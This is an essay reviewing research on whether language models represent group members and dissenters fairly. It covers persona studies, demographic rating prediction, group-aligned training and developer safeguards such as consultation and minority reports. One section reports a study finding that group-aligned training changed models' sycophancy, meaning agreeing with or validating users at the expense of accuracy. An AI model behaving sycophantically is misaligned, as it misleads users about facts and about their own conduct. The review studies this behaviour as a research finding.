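Elm Hollow's card players kept quiet because they had to live among their neighbours. They could have told a chatbot the truth, since it can't expel them or turn their friends against them. So replacing a human spokesperson with a model removes one problem that critics of leaders describe, at least where members trust that their answers stay private. But a spokesperson can also fail dissenters by leaving out their views, and a model can do this in every conversation. Several experiments offer evidence on how often that happens, though researchers have rarely asked real dissenters how a model treated them.

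### Answering as a member

The simplest way to align a model to a group is to tell it to answer as a member. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, tested this with 3,200 human participants, 16 American identities and four models from 2023: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models. They told each model to speak as, for example, a Black woman or a person with impaired vision, and collected 100 answers to each question. People with that identity answered the same questions in their own words, and other people answered as they imagined someone with that identity would.

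The models' answers were more alike than the members' answers for nearly every identity and on nearly every measure of variety. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, for example by how hard each answer made life sound, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 tended to fall into only three. When asked what it is like to be non-binary, the models repeatedly mentioned how hard it is to have one's pronouns ignored. The human participants gave more complicated accounts, and one participant used both "he" and "they".

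The models' answers also tended to resemble outsiders' imitations of a group more than members' own answers. For the question of what it is like to have a given identity, the researchers compared four models on six measures of similarity, giving 24 comparisons per identity. The models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for white people. When GPT-4 discussed immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see pictures of crowds at the border. The effect disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic.

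Wang and colleagues think models sound like outsiders because online text rarely records who wrote it. A passage that mentions a blind person may well be by a sighted author, so a model answering as a blind person is partly repeating what sighted people say, which is worse than relying on an unrepresentative member of the group.

Their explanation of flattening is less convincing. They blame the way models learn from text, which rewards them for predicting likely words. But suppose that 70% of a group's members would write A and 30% would write B, and that the model gives A a probability of q. Its average loss is

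−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q),

which is lowest when q is 0.7. Learning to predict text therefore rewards a model for keeping the 30%, provided that the text shows which group its authors belong to. Tuning towards high reward scores has no such property, and the researchers themselves suspect that this later training made the two GPT models especially flat. It is unlikely to be the whole story, because the open models were flatter than people too.

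The researchers tried two remedies. Giving the model a name such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man", usually brought its answers closer to those of Black participants. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more common, didn't help enough, because GPT-4 became incoherent before its opinions were as varied as people's.

This experiment measured the range of a group's answers but did not look separately at members who disagreed with the rest. A narrower range probably harms dissenters most, since unusual answers are the easiest to lose. Models can also understate the differences between groups. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that, on most scales, models placed different countries' values close together near the middle, far from the survey results.

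### Members with unusual views

An American liberal who wants more military spending is a dissenter in a small way, and such people are common. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) reports that in Pew survey data, 44.5% of Americans who called themselves liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side. The paper also tests whether models could speak for such people.

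They gave seven models, all now obsolete, a persona combining a demographic group with an opinion. Some opinions were typical of the group and others were unusual for it. They asked each model to write 50 statements that the person would agree with, and GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the persona's opinion or the opposite one. Its verdicts closely matched those of human judges on a sample of 1,200. The table gives the average share of statements that supported the persona's opinion.

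| Subject of the opinion | Opinion typical of the group | Opinion unusual for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 82.8% | 78.1% |

The average gap is 9.7 percentage points. This experiment comes closer than the others to measuring how models treat dissenters, although its dissenters were imaginary. The models were given the person's exact opinion and still sometimes gave the stereotypical one instead. A real dissenter may give a model much less information. A user who mentions that she is Catholic while asking about contraception may not say that she rejects the Church's teaching, which leaves the model with only the label "Catholic".

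The gap varied by topic even in 2024. GPT-3.5 fell from 100% to 83.5% on politics but showed no gap on gender. Models with reward-based tuning followed their personas better than models without it, but their statements were up to 58.2% less varied on one measure.

Direct repeats of this experiment on current models are hard to find. The nearest later test, *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), examined what a Llama model assumed about users who stated their age group but also said things stereotypical of another. When users said they were older adults, the model's answers to indirect questions fitted that group only about 58% of the time, compared with 77% to 85% for users who said they were adults. Adjusting the model's internal state towards the stated group raised the figure for older adults to between 65% and 67%. These users were in the same position as dissenters because they had told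 the model something about themselves that did not fit the stereotype, although the test concerned age rather than opinion. Newer models follow instructions better, so the gap that Liu and colleagues found may well have shrunk for users who state their opinions plainly.

### What a label says about one person

If most members of a group thought alike, a model could usually guess a member's opinion from the group's name. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people of things like the politeness of emails and the offensiveness of online comments. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to predict each person's rating.

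Giving the model a person's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions somewhat if it had already seen other ratings by that person, but identifying the individual rater helped far more. The demographic details made almost no difference for people whose ratings it had never seen. They had mainly helped with people whose combination of traits was unique in the data, because that combination identified them.

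*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in three sets of ratings. No single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people rated the same text. Overall agreement was between 63% and 71%, and two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

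Their explanation is useful because it also shows how a model can describe a group better without describing its dissenters any better. They split a person's judgement of a text into three parts:

judgement = c + d + e.

Here c is how people in general see the text, d is how far someone's demographic profile shifts that judgement, and e is whatever is peculiar to the person. Demographic details can help a model estimate c and d, but not e. If e has variance σ² and is independent from person to person, it adds σ² to the expected squared error when predicting one person's rating, but only σ²/n when predicting the average of n people's ratings. For 50 people, that is 2% of σ². Accordingly, demographic details barely improved the models' predictions of individual ratings but clearly improved their predictions of average ratings.

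A dissenter's disagreement with her group is mostly in e, the part that averaging removes. A developer who sees a model get better at predicting the group's average may think it understands the members better, even though it has learned nothing about the dissenter.

Demographic labels are still informative about some questions. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), the odds that a Black annotator would call a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a white annotator, even though differences between the tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in annotations. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) linked polarised ratings of toxic comments to the raters' ethnicity in all but one of the datasets it examined. Combinations of traits are also more informative than single traits, according to *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*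 (2026). In *PluriHarms* (2026), demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in people's ratings of harm when taken one by one, and 6.9% when the analysis included their interactions. Both figures were low because, by design, most of the variation came from the prompts.

These studies concern rude comments and harmful answers, which few groups have a doctrine about. Being an Orthodox Jew surely predicts whether someone drives on the Sabbath better than being a woman predicts how someone will rate an email. A developer can't assume either that the low figures carry over to religious belief or that members of a religion closely agree.

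### Training on a group's feedback

Developers can also train a model on members' ratings, but must then decide how to handle disagreement among the raters. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (AAAI 2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues compared five ways to do this. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's answers to prompts about gender. About three people rated each answer, and their ratings differed for 85% of the answers. The researchers trained seven models, none with more than 14 billion parameters, on the toxicity ratings, then used GPT-4o-mini to score how toxic the models' answers were.

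| What the researchers did with the ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged them | −0.229 |
| Took the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Used only one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Kept only answers rated unanimously | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority's rating, and the researchers conclude that disagreement is a useful signal which majority voting suppresses. This is a good reason to keep minority ratings. But averaging the ratings did almost as well, even though it hides dissent, because a 1 and a 5 have the same average as two 3s. So the advantage over majority voting may come from recording roughly how toxic people found an answer, rather than from keeping dissenters distinct. Training only on unanimous ratings may have done poorly simply because it left only about 15% of the answers to train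 on.

The 53% also doesn't measure whether dissenters were satisfied with the result, because GPT-4o-mini did the scoring and nobody asked the raters whom a majority vote had overruled. Some of them would probably have disliked a less toxic model. A man who saw nothing wrong with an answer that two other raters called toxic was also a dissenter, and a model that avoids such answers is further from his view.

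The ratings do show how divided ordinary demographic groups are. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, agreement about toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44 for white, Black, liberal, conservative, male and female raters. A developer who trains a model on "conservative feedback" is therefore training it on ratings that conservatives often disagree about.

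Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, removed disagreement within groups before training started. They took Pew survey questions and found the most common answer in each of 13 American groups, defined by party, gender, education, income or marital status. They then trained four open models, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, on pairs of replies. In each pair, the preferred reply argued for the group's most common answer and the rejected reply argued for some other answer, "including options a large minority chose".

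Direct preference optimisation, the method that worked best, tunes the model on such pairs using the Bradley–Terry formula, but without a separate reward model. If 55% of a group choose A and 45% choose B, and the pairs reflect that division, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is log(55/45), or about 0.20. If A is instead the preferred answer in every pair, the data look the same as they would for a unanimous group. A larger gap then always fits better, so training keeps pushing the model towards A until the developer stops it. The researchers also trained only on questions where the groups' most common answers differed, which leaves out much of what Democrats and Republicans have in common.

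The training worked by its own standard. On new questions where the groups' most common answers differed, the models picked their own group's answer 40.6% of the time, up from 29.1%. Just telling a model which group to speak for raised the figure only to 30.2%.

The researchers were mainly interested in side effects. They tested the models for sycophancy, which means agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy, using prompts that gave no hint of any group. Some prompts were Reddit posts by people who asked whether they had behaved badly and were told by other users that they had. Others were factual questions on which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. Training on Democrats' answers made three of the four models more validating towards the people in the posts, while training on Republicans' answers made all four less validating. But models trained on Democrats'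 answers gave up fewer correct answers when challenged.

After group alignment, the same model could become more sycophantic in one respect and less in another, validating the user more while accepting less of their account of a quarrel. These opposite changes largely cancelled out in a single average score. The researchers accept that some of the changes may reflect different moral judgements about the posts rather than greater sycophancy.

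The models were not tested on dissenters, but a dissenter might object to them. A Republican who disagrees with her party about abortion would get a model trained to argue against her view, and it might also respond less warmly when she asks about a quarrel with her sister. Telling the model her opinion on abortion could stop it from arguing against her but probably wouldn't make it warmer about her sister, because she would have no reason to connect the two problems.

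### How prolific posters become spokespeople

A model told to speak for a group gets much of its picture of that group from people who post online. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that online data make up most training text, and that many of the people who produced the data don't know developers are using them. Sometimes developers use such data explicitly to represent groups, as when OpinionGPT's developers used Reddit data to build add-ons that imitate particular genders, regions, age groups and political views, according to *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026).

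Text collected this way gives more weight to people who post more. On many sites, a few users write most of the posts. Pew Research Center found in 2019 that the most active 10% of American adults on Twitter wrote 80% of all tweets by American adults.

Imagine a forum for a congregation of 100 people, in which the ten most active members write 80% of the posts and the others share the rest equally. Thirty members think women should not preach, and eight of those thirty are among the ten most active. If everyone's posts express their own view, the proportion against women preaching is

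0.8 × 8/10 + 0.2 × 22/90 ≈ 0.69.

If a model learned this text perfectly, its estimate of the share of the congregation that opposes women preachers would be about 69%, when the true figure is 30%. If the prolific members had supported women preachers, the text could have contained almost no opposition. Filtering and later training change these proportions, so a count of posts isn't enough to predict a model's answers. But neither step adds the views of members who never posted.

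These prolific members are much like Salkin's informal representatives, since a user who accepts the model's answer treats their opinions as the group's. But a member who doesn't know she is speaking for anyone can't accept the duties Salkin asks of such representatives. She also can't correct the record, because no user will see her name.

This also limits what a developer gains by avoiding leaders. Mrs Salt held no office in Elm Hollow, but she expressed her opinions more than anyone else, and in an online congregation she would have written a great many posts.

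### Asking a model for the minority view

Most of these failures occur when someone asks a model for one answer. A user can instead ask how Catholics divide over contraception, or how those who reject the Church's teaching defend their view, and a model will usually answer. A bishop might be reluctant to make the dissenters' case, and few journalists would ask him to. This is a serious defence of models, and the results for unusual personas partly support it. When Liu and colleagues named the minority opinion, even models from 2023 expressed it in about 78% of their statements. But a user has to know that a minority opinion exists in order to name it, and someone who knows nothing about the group often won't.

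Asking for proportions avoids that difficulty, but the model has to get them right. In the study by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, the trained models that reasoned about raters' backgrounds had a mean squared error of 0.075, or a typical error of about 27 percentage points, when predicting what share of all raters would find a text offensive. Models given no information about the raters had a typical error of about 35 points. A model that is off by 27 points can easily mistake a minority for a majority. These models had at most 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better after similar training.

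A model can also score well overall while omitting a minority's view. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group that divides 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers, and a model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. By a common measure, half the sum of the absolute differences, the model's error is only 0.1, even though it leaves out the answer chosen by one member in ten. They recommend checking separately for missing answers. Their survey found no eligible study that tested whether a model covers the range of views within a country or a demographic subgroup.

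Changing the form of a question can shift a model's answers as much as people's answers differ between countries. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 survey questions. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for a number instead of the option's text, often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the standard deviation between the 15 countries whose people had answered the same questions. In a separate test, GPT-4o appeared to value the lives of some nationalities above others when it had to choose, but it always said it had no preference when that was an option.

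The researchers also told the models to answer as people from each of the 15 countries. With one published prompt, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries were from each other. A prompt that the researchers had optimised, using real questions and answers as examples, reduced the ratio to 1.94. Asking people in another country would have been a better way to learn what Nigerians think than asking a model to play a Nigerian. Some of the gap may arise because national figures are averages, and one person's answers also tend to be further from her country's average than national averages are from one another. The experiment compared models with whole countries, so it did not measure dissenters. But if changing the order of the options can move an answer that far, a developer should ask in several ways before concluding that a minority is small.

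These results favour models that can consult real survey data. A model that looks up Pew's survey of American Catholics, for example, can report how they divide over birth control without having to guess what either side thinks. It still has to guess for groups that nobody has surveyed.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A researcher could find out fairly directly whether models treat dissenters better than leaders do. The group would need an official position on a range of questions, and members who could answer safely. The researcher would first ask members privately what they think, and count as a dissenter on each question anyone who rejects the official position. Members would then read answers to the same questions from five sources, without knowing which was which:

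- a recognised leader of the group;
- a current model with no special training;
- the same model trained on the group's most common answers;
- the same model trained to match the proportions in a private survey;
- the same model told to state the main view and any substantial minority views.

Each member would say whether the answer described their own view fairly, and the researcher would check any proportions in it against the survey. In a second stage, members would ask the models for advice. Half the members would first mention only that they belong to the group, and the other half would also give their opinion. That would show how often a model attributes the majority's view to someone who doesn't hold it.

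The key comparison is between dissenters' ratings of the leader and of each model. If dissenters felt as badly treated by the model trained on common answers as by the leader, replacing him with that model would not have helped them. If they felt much better treated by the version that states minority views, the problem would be giving a single answer, and a leader who agreed to describe his critics' position might do just as well.

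Such a study would be large but feasible. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of dissenters who feel fairly described, a researcher would need about 385 dissenters for each source. If a fifth of the members dissent, the researcher would have to recruit about 1,900 members per source, or some 9,600 in all, though fewer would do if each member rated several sources. American Catholics could supply that many participants, but with a people of a few thousand, the researcher would have to rely on long interviews with a few dissenters, if any were willing to talk.

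## Whether safeguards can make a spokesperson trustworthy

Until somebody runs that experiment, developers will probably keep asking leaders what their groups value, because it is quick and leaders know a lot. Defenders of deference can accept most of the complaints about leaders and still argue that the faults can be corrected. A leader who asks members before she speaks, tells them afterwards what she said and lets them object is a better source than one who does not. Critics doubt that many leaders will do this when nobody can require it.

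### What a spokesperson owes the group

Salkin defends informal representatives only if they accept two sets of duties. She derives both from principles she thinks bind everyone, that we must not contribute to other people's oppression and that we must work to end it. The first set, "democracy within", concerns how representatives treat the people they speak for. The second, "justice without", concerns what they do for those people in front of an audience.

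Democracy within starts with consultation, but a spokesperson can rarely consult every member. About 40,000 Black residents of Montgomery rode the buses, so the boycott's organisers consulted ministers, doctors, union leaders and other prominent people instead. Salkin accepts this, though she warns that errors build up as a message passes from person to person. When members are hard to find, she asks the spokesperson to make a best effort. Many rape victims never report the crime, so someone who speaks for them can't know whether she has consulted a majority, but she can consult the victims she is able to reach.

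A representative must also be open with members about what she is doing, welcome their criticism and, in Salkin's later version, tolerate their dissent. If she can't meet one of these duties, the others become stricter. For example, undocumented migrants may be too well hidden to consult beforehand, so their representative has a stronger duty to tell them what she said and to offer them a safe way to complain. Salkin also wants representatives to train possible rivals, so that the group does not depend on one person.

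A representative's duties of "justice without", which concern justice for the group in the wider society, depend on the injustice the group faces. Making an audience aware that the group exists is sometimes enough, but in other cases a representative should say nothing. For example, telling the police where homeless people sleep may harm those people. A spokesperson for undocumented migrants might have the same reason to avoid an AI company whose model will answer anyone's questions.

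Salkin predicts that representatives who consult and listen will describe their groups more accurately, but she does not test this. The research on American politicians gives some reason to doubt it, since they seem to have assumed that the people who contacted them were representative of the whole district. A leader who holds open meetings could make the same mistake and become more confident in her view of the group. Consultation should improve accuracy only if she seeks out the members who stay at home and doesn't treat their silence as consent.

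Nobody can enforce these duties either. Salkin expects representatives to restrain themselves, which the worst ones won't do. The duties are still useful because members and outsiders don't have to prove that a leader was wrong about the group before complaining that he concealed a meeting or punished a critic.

### When the two sets of duties conflict

Salkin illustrates the conflict with the closed-door talks during the Montgomery boycott. She imagines that Martin Luther King had reached a good provisional deal on bus seating, that the city wanted an answer at once, and that the talks would collapse if he went back to the riders. The real talks broke down without a deal. In Salkin's version, King must choose between consulting the riders, as "democracy within" requires, and accepting the deal, as "justice without" requires.

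Salkin argues that an oppressed group should normally make its decisions democratically, even if it loses a good deal by doing so, though she does not claim to settle the matter. She disagrees with the view that people suffering under segregation need it to end and that consulting them is a luxury. Oppressed people have as strong a claim as anyone to be treated as equals, and a representative who decides for them is managing them. The representative also already has power over them, because they often have no other platform.

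Another reason to side with her is that the argument for accepting at once assumes King can tell how good the deal is for the riders, and consulting them is one of the best ways to find out. He could sincerely misjudge the deal, as Booker T. Washington presumably did with his bargain in Atlanta.

Salkin allows three exceptions. A representative has more freedom if the group has authorised her, if it has other ways to reach the same audience, or, rarely, if members face a danger such as violence or death and only she can prevent it. In the last case she must seek their approval soon afterwards. People are quick to claim this kind of urgency. The minister chairing the meeting that planned the boycott announced, "This is no time to talk; it is time to act," and refused to take questions until the others protested.

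The boycott also shows what real authorisation can look like. Only about 20 people were still at that meeting when they agreed to go ahead. But nearly all riders stayed off the buses the following Monday, when the organisers had hoped for 60%. Walking to work is tiring, so the riders' participation was much better evidence of support than silence would have been.

A scholar invited by an AI company to speak for her religion will seldom qualify for any of the exceptions. If the company wants a confidential answer by Friday because it is about to release a model, she should normally refuse to commit her group to anything. She can still give her own opinion and ask the company to label it as hers.

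### Dividing authority between state and group

Since leaders may not restrain themselves, some theorists would rather change the institutions around them. Ayelet Shachar described how policies that protect a minority can harm its weaker members, and she proposes that the state and the group share authority over those members. The legal scholar Eric Mitnick explains her scheme and its weaknesses in *Individual Vulnerability and Cultural Transformation* (2003).

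Shachar would divide each field of law into smaller matters and split them between the group and the state, so that neither controls a whole field. In marriage, for example, a religious court might decide who is married while the state divides the property. At fixed points, an individual could also move her case from one authority to the other, which would let her avoid some of the group's rules without leaving the group.

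Her main example is the Jewish wife who can't obtain a religious divorce without her husband's consent. Some husbands demand the house or custody of the children in return. Under Shachar's scheme, the wife could turn to the state at one of the fixed points, which could force the removal of whatever stopped her from remarrying. Shachar expects that few wives would need to do this, because religious leaders who feared losing cases to the state would have good reason to reinterpret their own law. Mitnick notes that some Orthodox leaders have already found ways to help these women.

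Mitnick's most serious objection is that a choice does little for someone who can't make it. He gives two examples based on real cases. Tribal authorities sentence one woman to death by stoning for having a child outside marriage, and order the gang rape of another because a boy in her family was seen with a girl of a higher caste. The women may not know that another court exists, let alone be able to reach it. Mitnick thinks the scheme needs to guarantee education, money and social support first, and that Shachar says too little about how to provide them.

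He also asks who would draw the dividing lines. Shachar leaves this to negotiation between the state and the group, and says vulnerable members must have a voice in it. But somebody has to negotiate for the group, and unless those members choose the negotiator, the scheme starts with the same problem it was meant to solve.

### Deliberation among the people affected

In *Gender and Justice in Multicultural Liberal States* (2006), the political theorist Monique Deveaux proposes that a group's members settle disputes over customs by debating them. She thinks these disputes are mostly struggles for power within the group, and only secondarily a clash between the group's values and liberal ones. If so, the people who live under a custom can often negotiate a compromise without agreeing on deeper principles.

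She sets three conditions: nobody may intimidate the participants, everyone with a stake must be able to take part, and the decision must remain open to revision. She does not require participants to accept equality between the sexes in advance. A chief who believes that women should obey their husbands will act on that belief whether or not he is allowed to state it, so she would rather he state it where women can answer him.

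Deveaux's case is South Africa after apartheid, where a coalition of women's groups defeated traditional leaders who wanted to exempt customary law from the new constitution's equality clause. In 1998, Parliament passed a law that gave wives in customary marriages equal status with their husbands. The law kept polygamy but required a man who wants another wife to ask a court to approve a contract about the family's property. Deveaux treats the decision not to ban polygamy as a legitimate result of deliberation, even if liberals may dislike it. The decision also had a practical advantage, since a ban could have left later wives with no legal claim on their husbands. She had already used this reform in *A Deliberative Approach to Conflicts of Culture* (2003) to argue that such conflicts come more from factions' interests than from deep moral differences.

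The compromise left judges many questions to settle. *Customary Marriage*, an article on the law about 25 years after apartheid, finds that conflicting interpretations have left the test for a valid customary marriage in disarray. In 2013, the Constitutional Court had to decide whether a Tsonga man could take a second wife without the first wife's consent. It collected sworn statements from traditional leaders and from people in polygamous marriages. Their accounts of the custom differed, so the court got a better picture of it than it would have by asking only the leaders. It ruled that future marriages of this kind would need the first wife's consent.

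Deliberation about land went much worse. *Effective Deliberative Inclusion of Women in Contexts of Traditional Political Authority* (Deveaux, 2016) describes how chiefs regained power in the countryside during the same period and, in many places, took away women's access to communal land. Parliament passed acts in 2003 and 2004 that strengthened the chiefs' control, although the Constitutional Court struck down the second in 2010. The same constitution had helped wives, but the chiefs had far more to lose over land because controlling it was their main source of power.

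Deveaux concludes that simply adding women to a chief's meeting may achieve little, because a woman who is subordinate at home is likely to be subordinate there too. One of her remedies is to let the excluded members deliberate without the leaders. This helps them form and express a view, but the chief still allocates the land. Mitnick's objection to Shachar therefore applies here too, since a woman who does not dare go to a state court probably does not dare contradict the chief.

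### Checks for a developer

An AI developer can borrow from all three proposals. Suppose a church has 4,000 adult members, and its moderator has told the developer that the church forbids remarriage after divorce.

The developer should first record how the moderator became the spokesperson, including who chose him, who could remove him and who else it considered. Salkin's test for audiences can guide this. Before treating someone as a group's spokesperson, an audience should have reason to think that he knows enough and is willing, and that the group has authorised him or would. It should also have an answer to any standing objection to using him. She admits these conditions are hard to meet. The developer can check most of them for an elected moderator, but it will often have to guess whether the group would approve of a theologian it met through a friend.

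It should also limit the topics on which it relies on him, which applies Shachar's division of authority on a small scale. The moderator can say what the church's rule is, but his office gives him no special knowledge of how members vote or bring up their children.

Then the company should publish what the spokesperson said in the church's name, preferably before training a model on it, so that members can object in time. The 2026 consultations fell short because participants signed confidentiality agreements, even if Anthropic later lifted them. A company can keep its own unpublished research and plans secret and still release what a guest told it about his religion.

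None of these steps would reveal that the moderator is sincerely wrong about his members. To find out, the developer has to ask the members privately and without his help, for much the same reason that Deveaux wants separate meetings. If it learns that a substantial number reject the rule, it should keep a minority report beside the official position, as it could with a statement from Polis or the Habermas Machine. The report should give the dissenting members' approximate share and their reasons in their own words.

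Finally, individual users should be able to depart from the group's default. If a member of the church mentions her religion and asks about remarrying, the model can tell her the church's rule. If she says she doesn't accept it, the model should respect that and help her without making her defend herself. This resembles Shachar's partial exit, but it is much cheaper than going to court, so more people could use it. Users still have to know that they can change the default, and a woman whose husband reads her messages may not dare to.

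### How many members to ask

If a share p of the members hold a view, the chance that n randomly chosen members all lack it is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose 10% of the church's members think divorced people should be free to remarry. If the developer asks 15 members at random, the chance that it misses this view is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%. It has to ask 29 to bring the chance below 5%.

| Share who hold the view | Chance that 15 random members all lack it | Members needed to bring the chance below 5% |
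|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.5% | 14 |
| 10% | 21% | 29 |
| 5% | 46% | 59 |
| 1% | 86% | 299 |

The number in the last column is roughly 3 divided by the share. These numbers are encouragingly small, since telephoning 59 people is affordable for a developer that can fly 15 guests to San Francisco.

Interviews can miss a view that people hide. If 10% of members favour remarriage but half of them would hide it from an interviewer, only 5% of members will express the view, and the chance of missing it with 29 people rises from about 5% to about 23%. A sample this small also gives only a rough estimate of how common a view is. If three of the 29 favour remarriage, the true share could easily be anywhere from 2% to 27%. To get within about three percentage points, the developer would need around 400 answers.

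The calculation fails for leaders because they are not a random sample of members. Churches tend to promote people who accept their rules. If only 2% of leaders favour remarriage, a random group of 15 leaders will include nobody with that view about 74% of the time, and the developer would have to ask 149 to bring that below 5%. If nobody can hold office without accepting the rule, the developer could ask every leader and never hear the view.

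Leaders who know one another add even less. Suppose 15 guests are five sets of three friends, and each set is drawn at random from the membership but shares a single opinion. The developer has then sampled only five opinions, and the chance of missing the 10% is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A company that finds its guests by asking earlier guests for names can easily end up with a sample like this.

### Where the checks fail

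*Dissenters may be exposed.* A church's leaders learn from a minority report that some members dissent, and may then have a reason to look for them. Leaving out names helps in a church of 4,000, but everyone who knows a woman could recognize her from a quotation about her divorce. It would be safer to paraphrase the dissenters' reasons and show them the report before publishing it. Salkin accepts that an outsider may speak for members of a group who would be in danger if they spoke for themselves, so the developer could also ask someone outside the church whom the dissenters trust, such as a lawyer, to make their case.

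*Small groups are hard to survey anonymously.* In a congregation of 40, a view that 10% hold belongs to four people, and a table that divides answers by age and sex might identify all of them. Pollsters can ask sensitive questions using randomised response. Each member tosses a coin in private, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether the coin determined a particular "yes", but the pollster can estimate the true share by doubling the proportion of yeses and subtracting 1.

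This works for large groups. If 200 out of 2,000 people would truthfully say yes, the estimate will usually fall between 6% and 14%. In the congregation of 40, the four dissenters always say yes, and so do about half of the other 36, but that number could easily range from 12 to 24. The estimate could then be anywhere from −20% to 40%, which is too wide a range to be useful. In a group this small, the developer has to choose between protecting the four dissenters and detecting them.

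It could instead look at what people do. When members quietly adapt or ignore a custom, Deveaux treats this as evidence of whether they accept it. If several divorced members have remarried elsewhere and still come to services, the congregation is probably less strict than its rule. This evidence is rough, but gathering it doesn't require anyone to admit breaking or rejecting a rule.

A group may refuse to let a developer survey its members. Indigenous governments in particular may object, and given how outsiders have used such data, their refusal doesn't suggest that they have something to hide. The developer shouldn't get around a refusal by recruiting a few hundred citizens online and presenting the result as the people's view. It can still listen to individuals who choose to speak for themselves, report the government's position as the government's, and say that it doesn't know how far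 citizens agree. A leader who wants to conceal dissent could exploit this restraint, so the case for accepting a refusal is much stronger when it comes from an elected government than from a self-appointed spokesman.

*Outsiders may pick convenient dissenters.* A technology company in California will find it easier to like a believer who wants her religion to become more liberal than one who thinks it is already too liberal. Quoting only the first would skew the minority report. It could also hurt her, because, as Deveaux observes, traditional authorities may discredit internal critics by linking them to outsiders' agendas. The developer should therefore choose its respondents by lot and, before seeing their views, decide how common a view must be to enter the report.
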